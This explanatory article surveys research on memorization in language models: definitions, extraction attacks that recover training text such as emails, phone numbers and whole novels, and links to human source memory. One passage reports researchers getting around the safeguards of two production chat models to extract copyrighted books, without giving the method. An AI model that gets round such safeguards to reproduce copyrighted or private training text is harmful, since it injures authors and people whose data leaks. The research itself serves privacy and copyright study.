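# Telling Generalization from Copying in Language Models, with Lessons from Human Source Memory

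## What do copying, generalizing and source memory mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents, called the training data, and it then produces sentences in response to what a user types. Some of those sentences also appear word for word in the training data. The same sentence can result from copying, where the model stored it or a near-identical version during training, or from generalization, where patterns found across many texts make those words likely.

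People have a similar difficulty with their own memories. They sometimes present a remembered idea as new without realizing that they remember it, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism. This raises two questions. What separates copying from generalization in a language model? And how might research on people's errors about the sources of their memories help us measure the difference?

OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced this sentence about a tower in Seattle: "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The institute publishes OLMo's training data, which comes to 3.2 billion documents for the largest version, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it within seconds. The tool found the sentence verbatim and displayed ten documents that contain it, but ten is the most it retrieves for any one phrase, so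 there may be more. The usual name is the World's Fair, so the wording might point to a particular source, or it might only be a common slip. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool finds as causes of the output.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The Space Needle was built for the 1962", it might give "World" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same question can receive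 different answers.

In tests for copying, the opening of a training text that researchers give to the model is the prefix, and the continuation they look for is the suffix. The probability of a whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prefix, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If each token in a suffix has a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.35 when it is ten tokens long and about 0.005 when it is fifty. Sampling therefore rarely produces a long exact continuation unless the model is nearly certain at almost every step.

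The probabilities come from the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers. Before training, the parameters and the predictions are close to random. During training, the program goes through the documents, compares its prediction at each point with the token that comes next, and changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Adjusting the parameters for the Space Needle sentence makes that sentence more probable. Because the model uses the same parameters for every text, the adjustment also shifts its predictions for other sentences about Seattle, fairs and dates, so the same process produces both storage and generalization.

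*SoK*, a survey of memorization in general-purpose models (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), divides training into three stages. Pretraining, the process just described, uses web pages, books and other documents and produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with suitable responses. In the last stage, people rate the model's answers, developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores answers, and they use those scores to adjust the language model further. The result is a chat-trained model. A base model given the first half of a web page tends to continue the page, while a chat-trained model may respond with a comment or a question about what the user wants. A chat-trained model's failure to continue a passage is therefore weak evidence that it has not stored the passage.

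No step in this procedure saves the documents in a list. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the company's models as sets of numbers, with code to interpret them, that retain no copies of the training data. An estimate of how much a model can store supports part of this description. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly one bit, enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question, for every 500 tokens of training text.

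But that is an average, and a model can memorize almost all of some texts and hardly any of others. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) examined four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta. They paired each with a book that the same author published after the training data ended. A passage of the older book counted as memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but only one passage of another book, *Killer Instinct*. A model's weights can therefore encode much of a novel, even though they are only numbers. But most of the memorized passages are too improbable to turn up in ordinary use. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word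 for word.

### Match and dependence

Whether the Space Needle sentence matches a training text, exactly or nearly, is easy to confuse with whether the output depended on the model's exposure to that text. Anyone with access to the training data can search it for a match. The output depended on the text if the model would not have produced the sentence had the developers left the text out and kept everything else the same. A search can't show this, so testing it takes a second model, trained without the text, or some stand-in for one. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four cases.

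| | The output depended on exposure to a particular training text | The output did not depend on such exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **The output matches a training text** | Copying. The model produces the Space Needle sentence, and a model trained without it produces something else. | A predictable match. The model produces the sentence, and would have done so anyway, because the date is well known and the phrasing ordinary. |
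| **The output matches no training text** | Content in new words. The model gives the date in a sentence of its own, but only because one document supplied it. | Free generalization. The model produces a new sentence about visiting Seattle that no single document made possible. |

Because there are ten documents, "exposure to that text" can mean exposure to one copy or to all of them, and whether the model's output depends on that exposure may differ between the two. If developers removed one document, the model would probably still produce the sentence, because nine would remain. If they removed all ten and every near-duplicate (a text that differs in only a few words), the result might change.

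Predictable matches are common. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of the training text "The murder was committed by John Doe". John Doe is a stock placeholder name, so a model may supply it without relying on that text. They took sequences from the training data of two model families, Llama and OPT, and measured how probable each suffix remained after many other prefixes from the same data. By this measure, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria label as memorized were common text. The test involves no retraining, so it provides only indirect evidence about dependence. It would also count a slogan as common text if the model had stored it because it occurs everywhere.

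Cooper and colleagues measured predictable matches using text that the model could not have stored. They gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.84% of passages from articles dated after the training data ended. A few of the later articles repeat older text, but storage cannot explain the other matches. So about a quarter of the apparent copying would be expected even if the model had never processed the passages. The comparison does not identify which passages make up that quarter.

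A model can also match its training text by calculating. Morris and colleagues imagine a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that outputs those digits may have stored the line or worked out the number.

Computer code provides evidence of the reverse, where output depends on a training text without matching it, because two programs can do the same thing in different words. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) selected functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) with meaningful logic from the training data of four models. They gave each model the opening of a function and let it write the rest. AI coding agents then ran the original and the model's version on the same inputs. For 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, the model's version differed in text but behaved like the original on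 at least 80% of the inputs, while a reference model without the same exposure produced nothing equivalent. The reference models were mostly earlier stages of the same training run. They lacked a whole batch of later data, not just the one function, so the experiment only approximates removing a single text.

An answer that depends on training documents but matches none of them is not always a reworded copy. Hartmann and colleagues describe training documents that state that one person is a student of another, and that the second is a professor at a certain university. A model that names the university where the first person studies may be inferring it. The answer depends on both statements but appears in no document. In this case the model has generalized from facts that it had to store, and a test for dependence alone would not distinguish its answer from a reworded copy.

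### The meanings of memorization

Researchers usually discuss these matters under the name "memorization", and the word has several technical meanings. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) lists five:

- discoverable memorization: given the prefix of a training text, the model produces the suffix verbatim
- eidetic memorization: the model can output a string that occurs in only a few training documents
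- canary memorization: the model has stored an invented string that researchers planted in the training data
- counterfactual memorization: the model predicts a text better than it would have without that text in its training data
- distributional memorization: the model's output probabilities follow how often related phrases occur in the training data

The Space Needle sentence could easily count as discoverably memorized, which requires the model's output to match the training text, without being counterfactually memorized, which requires the output to depend on the model having trained on that text. What extraction demonstrates also depends on the definition of memorization used, since extraction means getting a model to output text and then confirming that the text is in its training data. Morris and colleagues define memorization as the number of bits a trained model saves when used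 to compress a text. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, counts a generated image as memorized if it is close enough to some image in the training set.

Hartmann and colleagues survey six kinds of content that a model can memorize: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, statistical properties of the training data, and the goals that developers train into it. They define memorization roughly as learning that involves little generalization. Repeating a fact from a document requires no generalization, imitating a writer's style requires some, and inventing a story requires a great deal. The researchers found no clear boundary along this scale and chose not to draw one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a later survey, still calls memorization "deeply intertwined" with learning and generalization.

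Morris and colleagues drew a formal line, though its position depends on the choice of a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of that kind of text. They subtract whatever the reference model could already predict and call the remainder unintended memorization. Pham's results also suggest a gradual change, at least in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models reproduced their training images when they had few of them and produced new images when they had many. In between, they produced both, along with a third type of image that was not in the training set but that they generated repeatedly.

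### Item memory and source memory

Psychologists call memory for information itself item memory, and memory for where, when or how a person acquired it source memory. A man who hears a joke from a colleague and tells it to the same colleague a month later has remembered the joke but forgotten who told it to him. Johnson and Mitchell list this mistake among the trivial source errors in their encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*. A more serious error is mistaking a memory of a dream for a memory of a real event.

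Experiments test item memory and source memory with separate questions. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, showed people words at the top or bottom of a screen. They later asked whether each word was old or new, to test item memory, and then where an old word had appeared, to test source memory.

In another study, *Habitual sleep is associated with both source memory and hippocampal subfield volume*, children watched videos in which a person or a puppet taught them twelve facts, such as that a group of rhinos is called a crash. A week later, the children had to answer questions and name the source of each answer. Some questions were about things most children already know, such as the color of the sky. A child who answers "blue" is right but did not learn it from the puppet. Such an answer is the human counterpart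 of a predictable match, and the experimenters could recognize it because they had controlled what the videos taught.

Johnson and Mitchell explain source errors as mistaken inferences. A memory typically has no label that identifies its origin, so people infer the origin from features such as the amount of visual detail, and from their beliefs about what memories of real events, dreams and inferences are usually like. They often make this inference quickly and sometimes get it wrong. A language model also has no list of its sources to consult, but its parameters may not contain anything like the features people rely on.

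Psychologists also distinguish episodic from semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, such as reading *1984* in Hyde Park yesterday. Semantic memory is general knowledge that isn't tied to such an event, for example that George Orwell wrote *1984*. This boundary can blur too, since a person who recalls an event often enough may end up simply knowing that it happened, as Haridi, Schulz and Thalmann (2025) point out in *Context Size and Set Size Effects*.

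Research on language models has already borrowed these two terms, though loosely. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, took from them the idea that a model should acquire general knowledge and avoid storing the specific contents of single documents. But episodic memory includes the occasion on which something happened, and a model that continues a novel word for word gives no sign of having stored the occasion on which it processed the book. In that respect it resembles the man who remembers the joke but not its source.

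## What do extraction attacks show a model has stored?

Nobody can read a model's parameters as text, so researchers usually look in its output for what it has stored. They call trying to extract training data an attack, even on their own model, because the early work concerned privacy. Training data can include phone numbers, addresses and private messages. Copyright lawsuits have since given people another reason to measure how much a model can reproduce.

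### Planted canaries

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested models with canaries, which are strings planted in the training data. Suppose a canary is "The locker code is" followed by six random digits. There are a million possible codes, and nothing else in the training data favors the planted one. After training, the researchers compute the probability the model gives the sentence with each code, then sort the codes from most to least probable. The planted code's position is its rank. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe the rank as the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying the codes in that order.

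The exposure score expresses the rank in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

The planted code's exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, if it comes first in the list, and 1 if it comes halfway down. A model that had never trained on the canary would be equally likely to put the code at any position, so the code would reach an exposure of 10 or more only about once in a thousand trials. Researchers can calculate this baseline rate because the digits are random, whereas they have to estimate it for ordinary text.

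Exposure can also detect storage that the model's output would not reveal. A code ranked tenth has an exposure of 16.6, far above chance, although the model assigns a higher probability to nine wrong codes. But researchers have to plant canaries before training, and canaries differ from most real text. They therefore measure how readily a model stores odd strings and do not identify which real documents it has stored.

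### Searching a model's own output

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues looked for real training text in the output of OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated several hundred thousand passages and, because most output is not copied, ranked them by signs that GPT-2 had stored them. One sign was that GPT-2 gave a passage a much higher probability than a smaller model did. The comparison was needed because a model also gives high probabilities to dull or repetitive text. The researchers then checked 1,800 of the top-ranked passages, first on the web and then, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. They confirmed 604 as training text, some of which contained real people's contact details.

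This design shows that a model outputs training text, but it can't show what share of the training data the model has stored. The researchers see only what the model generates and never test the documents that don't appear in its output.

### Prefixes and suffixes

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave a model the prefix of a training text and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens (about 38 words) exactly. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and the most common version of the test also uses a 50-token prefix. The extraction rate is the share of tested texts for which the model succeeds. Developers often report this rate when they release a model.

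The 2022 paper found that extraction increases with model size, the number of times a text occurs in the training data, and the length of the prefix. Hayes and colleagues later found the same effects of model size and repetition. They tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, on 10,000 emails from that data, all from the energy company Enron. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of the emails from the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter model. They also tested phone numbers, and the model was more likely to reproduce those that occur more often in the data.

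Prefix length can greatly affect how much text can be extracted. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The suffixes they could extract covered about 12.5% of the book with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A short prefix might begin many different texts, while a long one leaves fewer plausible continuations.

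A long prefix does not make a passage extractable simply by revealing what comes next. If it did, every passage would become extractable with a long enough prefix, but long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which was also in the training data, could not be extracted at any prefix length the researchers tried. Longer prefixes also failed to make the distinctive text of books published after training extractable.

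### The probability of extraction

Greedy decoding produces one continuation per prefix, so the test has a yes-or-no result, and a single token can decide it. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at the first 36 steps of a suffix and second at the 37th. Greedy decoding produced the wrong token there and then continued with different text. If it had produced the correct token, it would have completed the suffix, because the correct token ranked first at every remaining step.

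Hayes and colleagues therefore computed the probability that the model produces the whole suffix under sampling. They used top-k sampling with k = 40, which draws each token from the 40 most probable ones. In this example the probability was 16.2%. The greedy test counts the passage as not extracted, but someone who repeated the request would get the exact text about once in six attempts.

If p is the probability of producing the suffix in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of producing it at least once in n attempts is:

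P(at least once in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a suffix has a probability of 0.01, each sample misses it with probability 0.99, and 100 samples all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore about 63% in 100 samples and about 95% in 300. For a suffix with a probability of 0.001, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

Researchers who have the model's probabilities can avoid drawing these samples by running the model once over the known text and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by generating 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed.

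Counting suffixes that appear only after many attempts raises the measured rate considerably. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of Enron emails, while sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but a lower rate under sampling.

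The greedy rate can also exaggerate what a user would encounter. When Hayes and colleagues counted only suffixes that were 99.9% certain to appear within the allowed attempts, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 169 attempts per email to match its greedy rate.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce a suffix by luck. To measure this, the researchers also tested the model on spam emails it had not trained on. They counted an email as reproduced if its suffix had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts. The model reproduced 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones. Luck or predictable wording could therefore explain only a small part of the result, although spam is not a perfect match for office email.

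### Small differences in wording

A model may reproduce a stored passage with a different dash or spelling, and a test for exact matches counts that as a failed extraction. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five edits in a 50-token suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

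The probability of a near match is the sum of the probabilities of all the variants close enough to the original, and there are far too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing just two tokens in a suffix of 50 allows more than a trillion variants. The researchers instead used beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step, in this case 20. They then added up the probabilities of the final continuations that were within five edits of the original. Because this sum leaves out some variants, it can be too low but never too high.

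They applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, using passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. In the sampling tests, a passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

| Test | Exact match only | Up to five edits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability under sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most permissive test found about four times as many passages as the standard test did in the same model. The rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia passages written after the training data ended.

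Exact matching misses more memorized text in larger models. In tests of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, allowing edits added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter model. For about four-fifths of the 1,606, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 the sampling method allowed. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel, with different punctuation and spelling, or may have learned how such details normally vary.

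### Books in open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so researchers can run the models and compute these probabilities. The 2025 study that tested *Beloved* covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers used to train several models, including the Llama and Pythia families.

Cooper and colleagues tested a 50-token prefix and suffix at every tenth character of each book. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extractable suffix. The table gives the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* for three models trained on Books3. Each column uses a different minimum probability for counting a suffix as extractable.

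| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

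Most of the models stored little of most of the 200 books, so training on a book does not guarantee that a model stores much of it. The extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B averaged only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3, yet the model had stored nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Larger models generally store more, but this can fail to hold for a single book. In the last column, Pythia 12B has a higher figure for *Sandman Slim* than a Llama model almost six times its size.

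Models of similar size differed too. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Within the Llama family, newer versions generally stored more than older ones of similar size. The study does not establish the causes. Popular books probably have more copies and quotations elsewhere in the training data, which would fit the known effect of repetition, but developers also train their models differently. It isn't known whether Books3 was in the training data for Qwen or DeepSeek.

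Coverage describes short passages, each prompted with its own prefix from the real book, so it doesn't show that a model can write out the whole book. One error could lead the model away from the original. Cooper and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*. Given only a few opening words and the chapter numbers, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

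### Books from production models

Companies offer production models through websites and programming interfaces and usually keep the parameters private. They train the models for chat and add filters and other safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models, all of which now have successors (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model a short opening from a book and asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the text.

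The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the book's opening when asked directly, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, though the researchers also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude.

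For these percentages, Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words. Gemini produced the longest single passage of *Harry Potter*, at 9,070 words. Retellings did not count, so GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* even though it continued the book with the right characters and similar events in different sentences. That score doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 had stored the book's content in some other form.

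The percentages do not rank the four models by how much they have stored, because the researchers used different settings for each model and most of the results come from a single run. GPT-4.1's score is especially hard to interpret because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter, they recovered more text. The model also sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. Chat training can hide stored text without removing it, and so can a filter that blocks the text before it reaches the user, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

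### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with markers in place of the missing tokens and replaces them over a series of steps, in any order. It can use the words on both sides of a gap, so a test that supplies only a prefix covers just one of the ways it might reproduce training text.

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data and then on the Enron emails. They gave each model the text preceding each of 3,000 email addresses and counted an address as extracted if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. The left-to-right model yielded 213 addresses. The diffusion model yielded 16 when it filled in one token at a time and none when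 it filled in all the tokens at once.

The number of steps matters because each correct token helps the model predict the others. Luo and colleagues proved that using more steps cannot lower the probability of an exact match, provided that the order of recovery stays fixed and correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. The effect was larger in LLaDA-8B, a bigger diffusion model, which produced 9 addresses in a single step and 179 when it generated one token at a time.

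The gap between the two designs narrows when the test uses text on both sides of the hidden part. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, trained LLaDA-8B on 10,000 Enron emails and tested it on 100-token passages with half the tokens visible. The model recovered 1.95% of the email addresses when the visible tokens were at the start of the passage, and 6.33% when they were split between the two ends. When the researchers hid only the address, it recovered 40.5%. Before training on the emails, it had recovered only 1.4%, so it could not have guessed most of the addresses from the surrounding text.

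For comparison, Wang and Asokan also trained Llama 2 7B, which writes from left to right, on the emails. It recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. When they also used the text after each address to choose among 16 candidates, it recovered about 50%. Llama 2 was still ahead, but by much less than in a comparison using only the preceding text.

They then trained LLaDA further on unrelated prompts and responses. It still recovered some email addresses, though fewer, and about as many phone numbers as before. This is direct evidence that later training can leave stored text in place. In both studies, however, the models trained on the emails in a separate final stage, and Wang and Asokan's went through them five times. The results indicate what diffusion models can store and how to detect it, but not how much released models have kept from pretraining.

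### What success and failure establish

A long, distinctive passage is strong evidence of copying because a model is very unlikely to produce one otherwise. Cooper and colleagues' study of books tested Llama models on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every 50-token suffix had a probability below one in a quadrillion, far below the study's extraction threshold of one in a thousand. Short or commonplace matches are weaker evidence, since a model may produce them without copying.

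A successful extraction of this kind shows that the model's parameters hold enough information to reproduce the passage from the prompt. It also shows that the training data contained the passage or a near-duplicate, even when the developer keeps the data secret. Ahmed and colleagues relied on this reasoning for the four production models they tested. As a check, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not get even a loose match to its opening.

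Extracting a passage from a model doesn't show which document the model learned it from. Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and the model had probably learned them from other sources. Extracting one passage also doesn't prove that the model has stored the pages around it.

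A failed extraction shows much less than a successful one. The prefix may have been too short, the decoding method may have chosen a wrong token, the model may have refused, or the stored version may have differed by a comma. Hartmann and colleagues note that extraction captures only the information that known methods can reach, so it underestimates what a model has stored. If the matches it counts are really copies, an extraction rate is a lower bound on how much the model has stored.

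A model may have stored far more text than extraction attacks recover. In the comparison of older and newer books described earlier, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token suffix counted as memorized if its probability exceeded a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore count as memorized in any of the books, but someone sampling from the model would need about 10²⁰ attempts, on average, to see it once.

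## Does a match with the training text prove copying, and does no match rule it out?

Exact matches and copying can each occur without the other. A model is most likely to match the training text without copying it when the opening of a passage has only one sensible continuation, as in a table of contents that begins "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3".

### Predictable text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages that the Pythia models reproduce from their training data. Given 32 tokens, a model had to produce the next 32 exactly. The researchers sorted the passages into three groups, which they named after the ways people remember things:

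- Recitation: the training data contains at least six copies of the passage. Many of these are software licenses, religious texts or standard wording from web pages.
- Reconstruction: there are fewer copies, but the passage repeats a short sequence or counts upward, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollection: there are fewer copies and no such pattern.

Recitation accounted for most of the passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of passages in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion), while reconstruction barely increased. Even a small model can continue a number sequence, but larger models reproduce more text that is both rare and hard to predict.

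A model could complete a reconstructed passage even if the training data had never contained it. But the groups depend on the text, not on how the model produced it. A number sequence with six copies counts as recitation, although the model may simply have continued the count. Reconstruction also covers only two kinds of pattern, so other predictable passages can count as recollection.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the groups correspond to differences inside the model. They trained classifiers to identify a passage's group from the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The classifiers did worst on recollection, scoring 64.7% out of a possible 100%. They did better when the passages were instead divided into two groups, guessed and recalled. Guessed passages have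 a suffix that follows a simple pattern or largely repeats the prefix, and recalled passages are all the others. The lowest score was then 89.0%. Fewer groups are easier to tell apart, but the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

One passage, a list of file paths from a software project, had five copies in the training data and initially counted as recollection. Dentan and colleagues reclassified it as a guess because each line repeats most of the line before it. They suspect that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion, because many apparent cases are predictable or have near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. Attention weights alone can't prove this, since a model might process two passages in similar ways but have stored only one of them.

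### Passages that survive deletion

A more direct test is to delete a passage from the training data and retrain the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) to examine a common definition, which counts a text as part of the training data if it shares a run of n consecutive tokens, called an n-gram, with any training document. Developers use such rules to check whether test questions have leaked into the training data. Meta's check for Llama 3 looked for shared runs of eight tokens.

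The researchers trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. In the same kind of test on a small OLMo model, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found many such passages, especially license notices and other boilerplate.

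Liu and colleagues then deleted the passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies of the full 50 tokens, the new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Their strictest filter deleted every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with any of the passages, and the new models still completed about 1%. That filter removed about 31% of the training data, so part of the drop may come from having less text to learn from.

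Most of the 40% was not original composition. One passage, about the origin and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family, came from a surname website that has similar text for other families. Deleting the exact McSweeney passage leaves those other pages in place, so the model only has to insert the surname from the prefix into a stored template, which takes a little generalization. The researchers checked a few randomly chosen passages and found near-duplicates of each.

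The passages that survived the strictest filter were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on other data could complete a larger share of these passages, which suggests they were predictable. Among the surviving passages, the researchers found no creative generalization, meaning a completion that neither similar texts nor a recognizable pattern could explain.

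These results make it hard to choose a value of n. If n is 50, the filtered data does not contain the McSweeney passage but contains nearly everything a model needs to produce it. If n is 5, ordinary phrases count as matches.

Someone could also exploit the definition on purpose. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models had almost certainly not trained on, including a tweet and a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, at different positions each time. After training on altered versions of the tweet, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original word for word. The versions together contained the whole tweet, though none contained a long stretch of it. Another method, which cut a text into chunks and surrounded them with random tokens, mostly failed when the chunks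 were short.

Cooper and colleagues use a more flexible definition when they compare older and newer books. They count a passage as part of the training data if it is within a set number of edits of some training passage of the same length. This can cover pages that differ only in a surname, but the limit would have to be very high to cover versions in which half the tokens are random.

### Copying without an exact match

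In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped a model from producing any exact match with its training data. The model still leaked training text. Small changes to the style of a prompt easily got around the filter, and sometimes the original prompt did too.

Near-duplicates also affect what a model stores. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token canaries in the training data of four small models, along with altered copies of each canary. They measured how well the models' token probabilities distinguished these canaries from similar ones left out of training, and compared the effect of the altered copies with that of exact copies. The table gives results for GPT-Neo 1.3B. A value of 1 means that an altered copy strengthened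 the model's memory of the canary as much as an exact copy would.

| Change to the copy | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token stretches | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
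| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with ten plausible replacements each therefore had more effect than one exact copy. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model assembles its memory of a text from similar ones. The data always contained the exact canary once, so the experiment measures how much altered copies add. Liu and colleagues' deletion experiments show that altered copies are sometimes enough by themselves.

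Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases had a larger effect than Llama's, but they also shared more wording with the canary, with an average of 29 four-token runs in common against about 8. The test measures memory of the canary's exact wording, so this result does not mean that models learn little from paraphrases. A model could learn a fact from ten paraphrases without being able to recite any of them. Shilov and colleagues also note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

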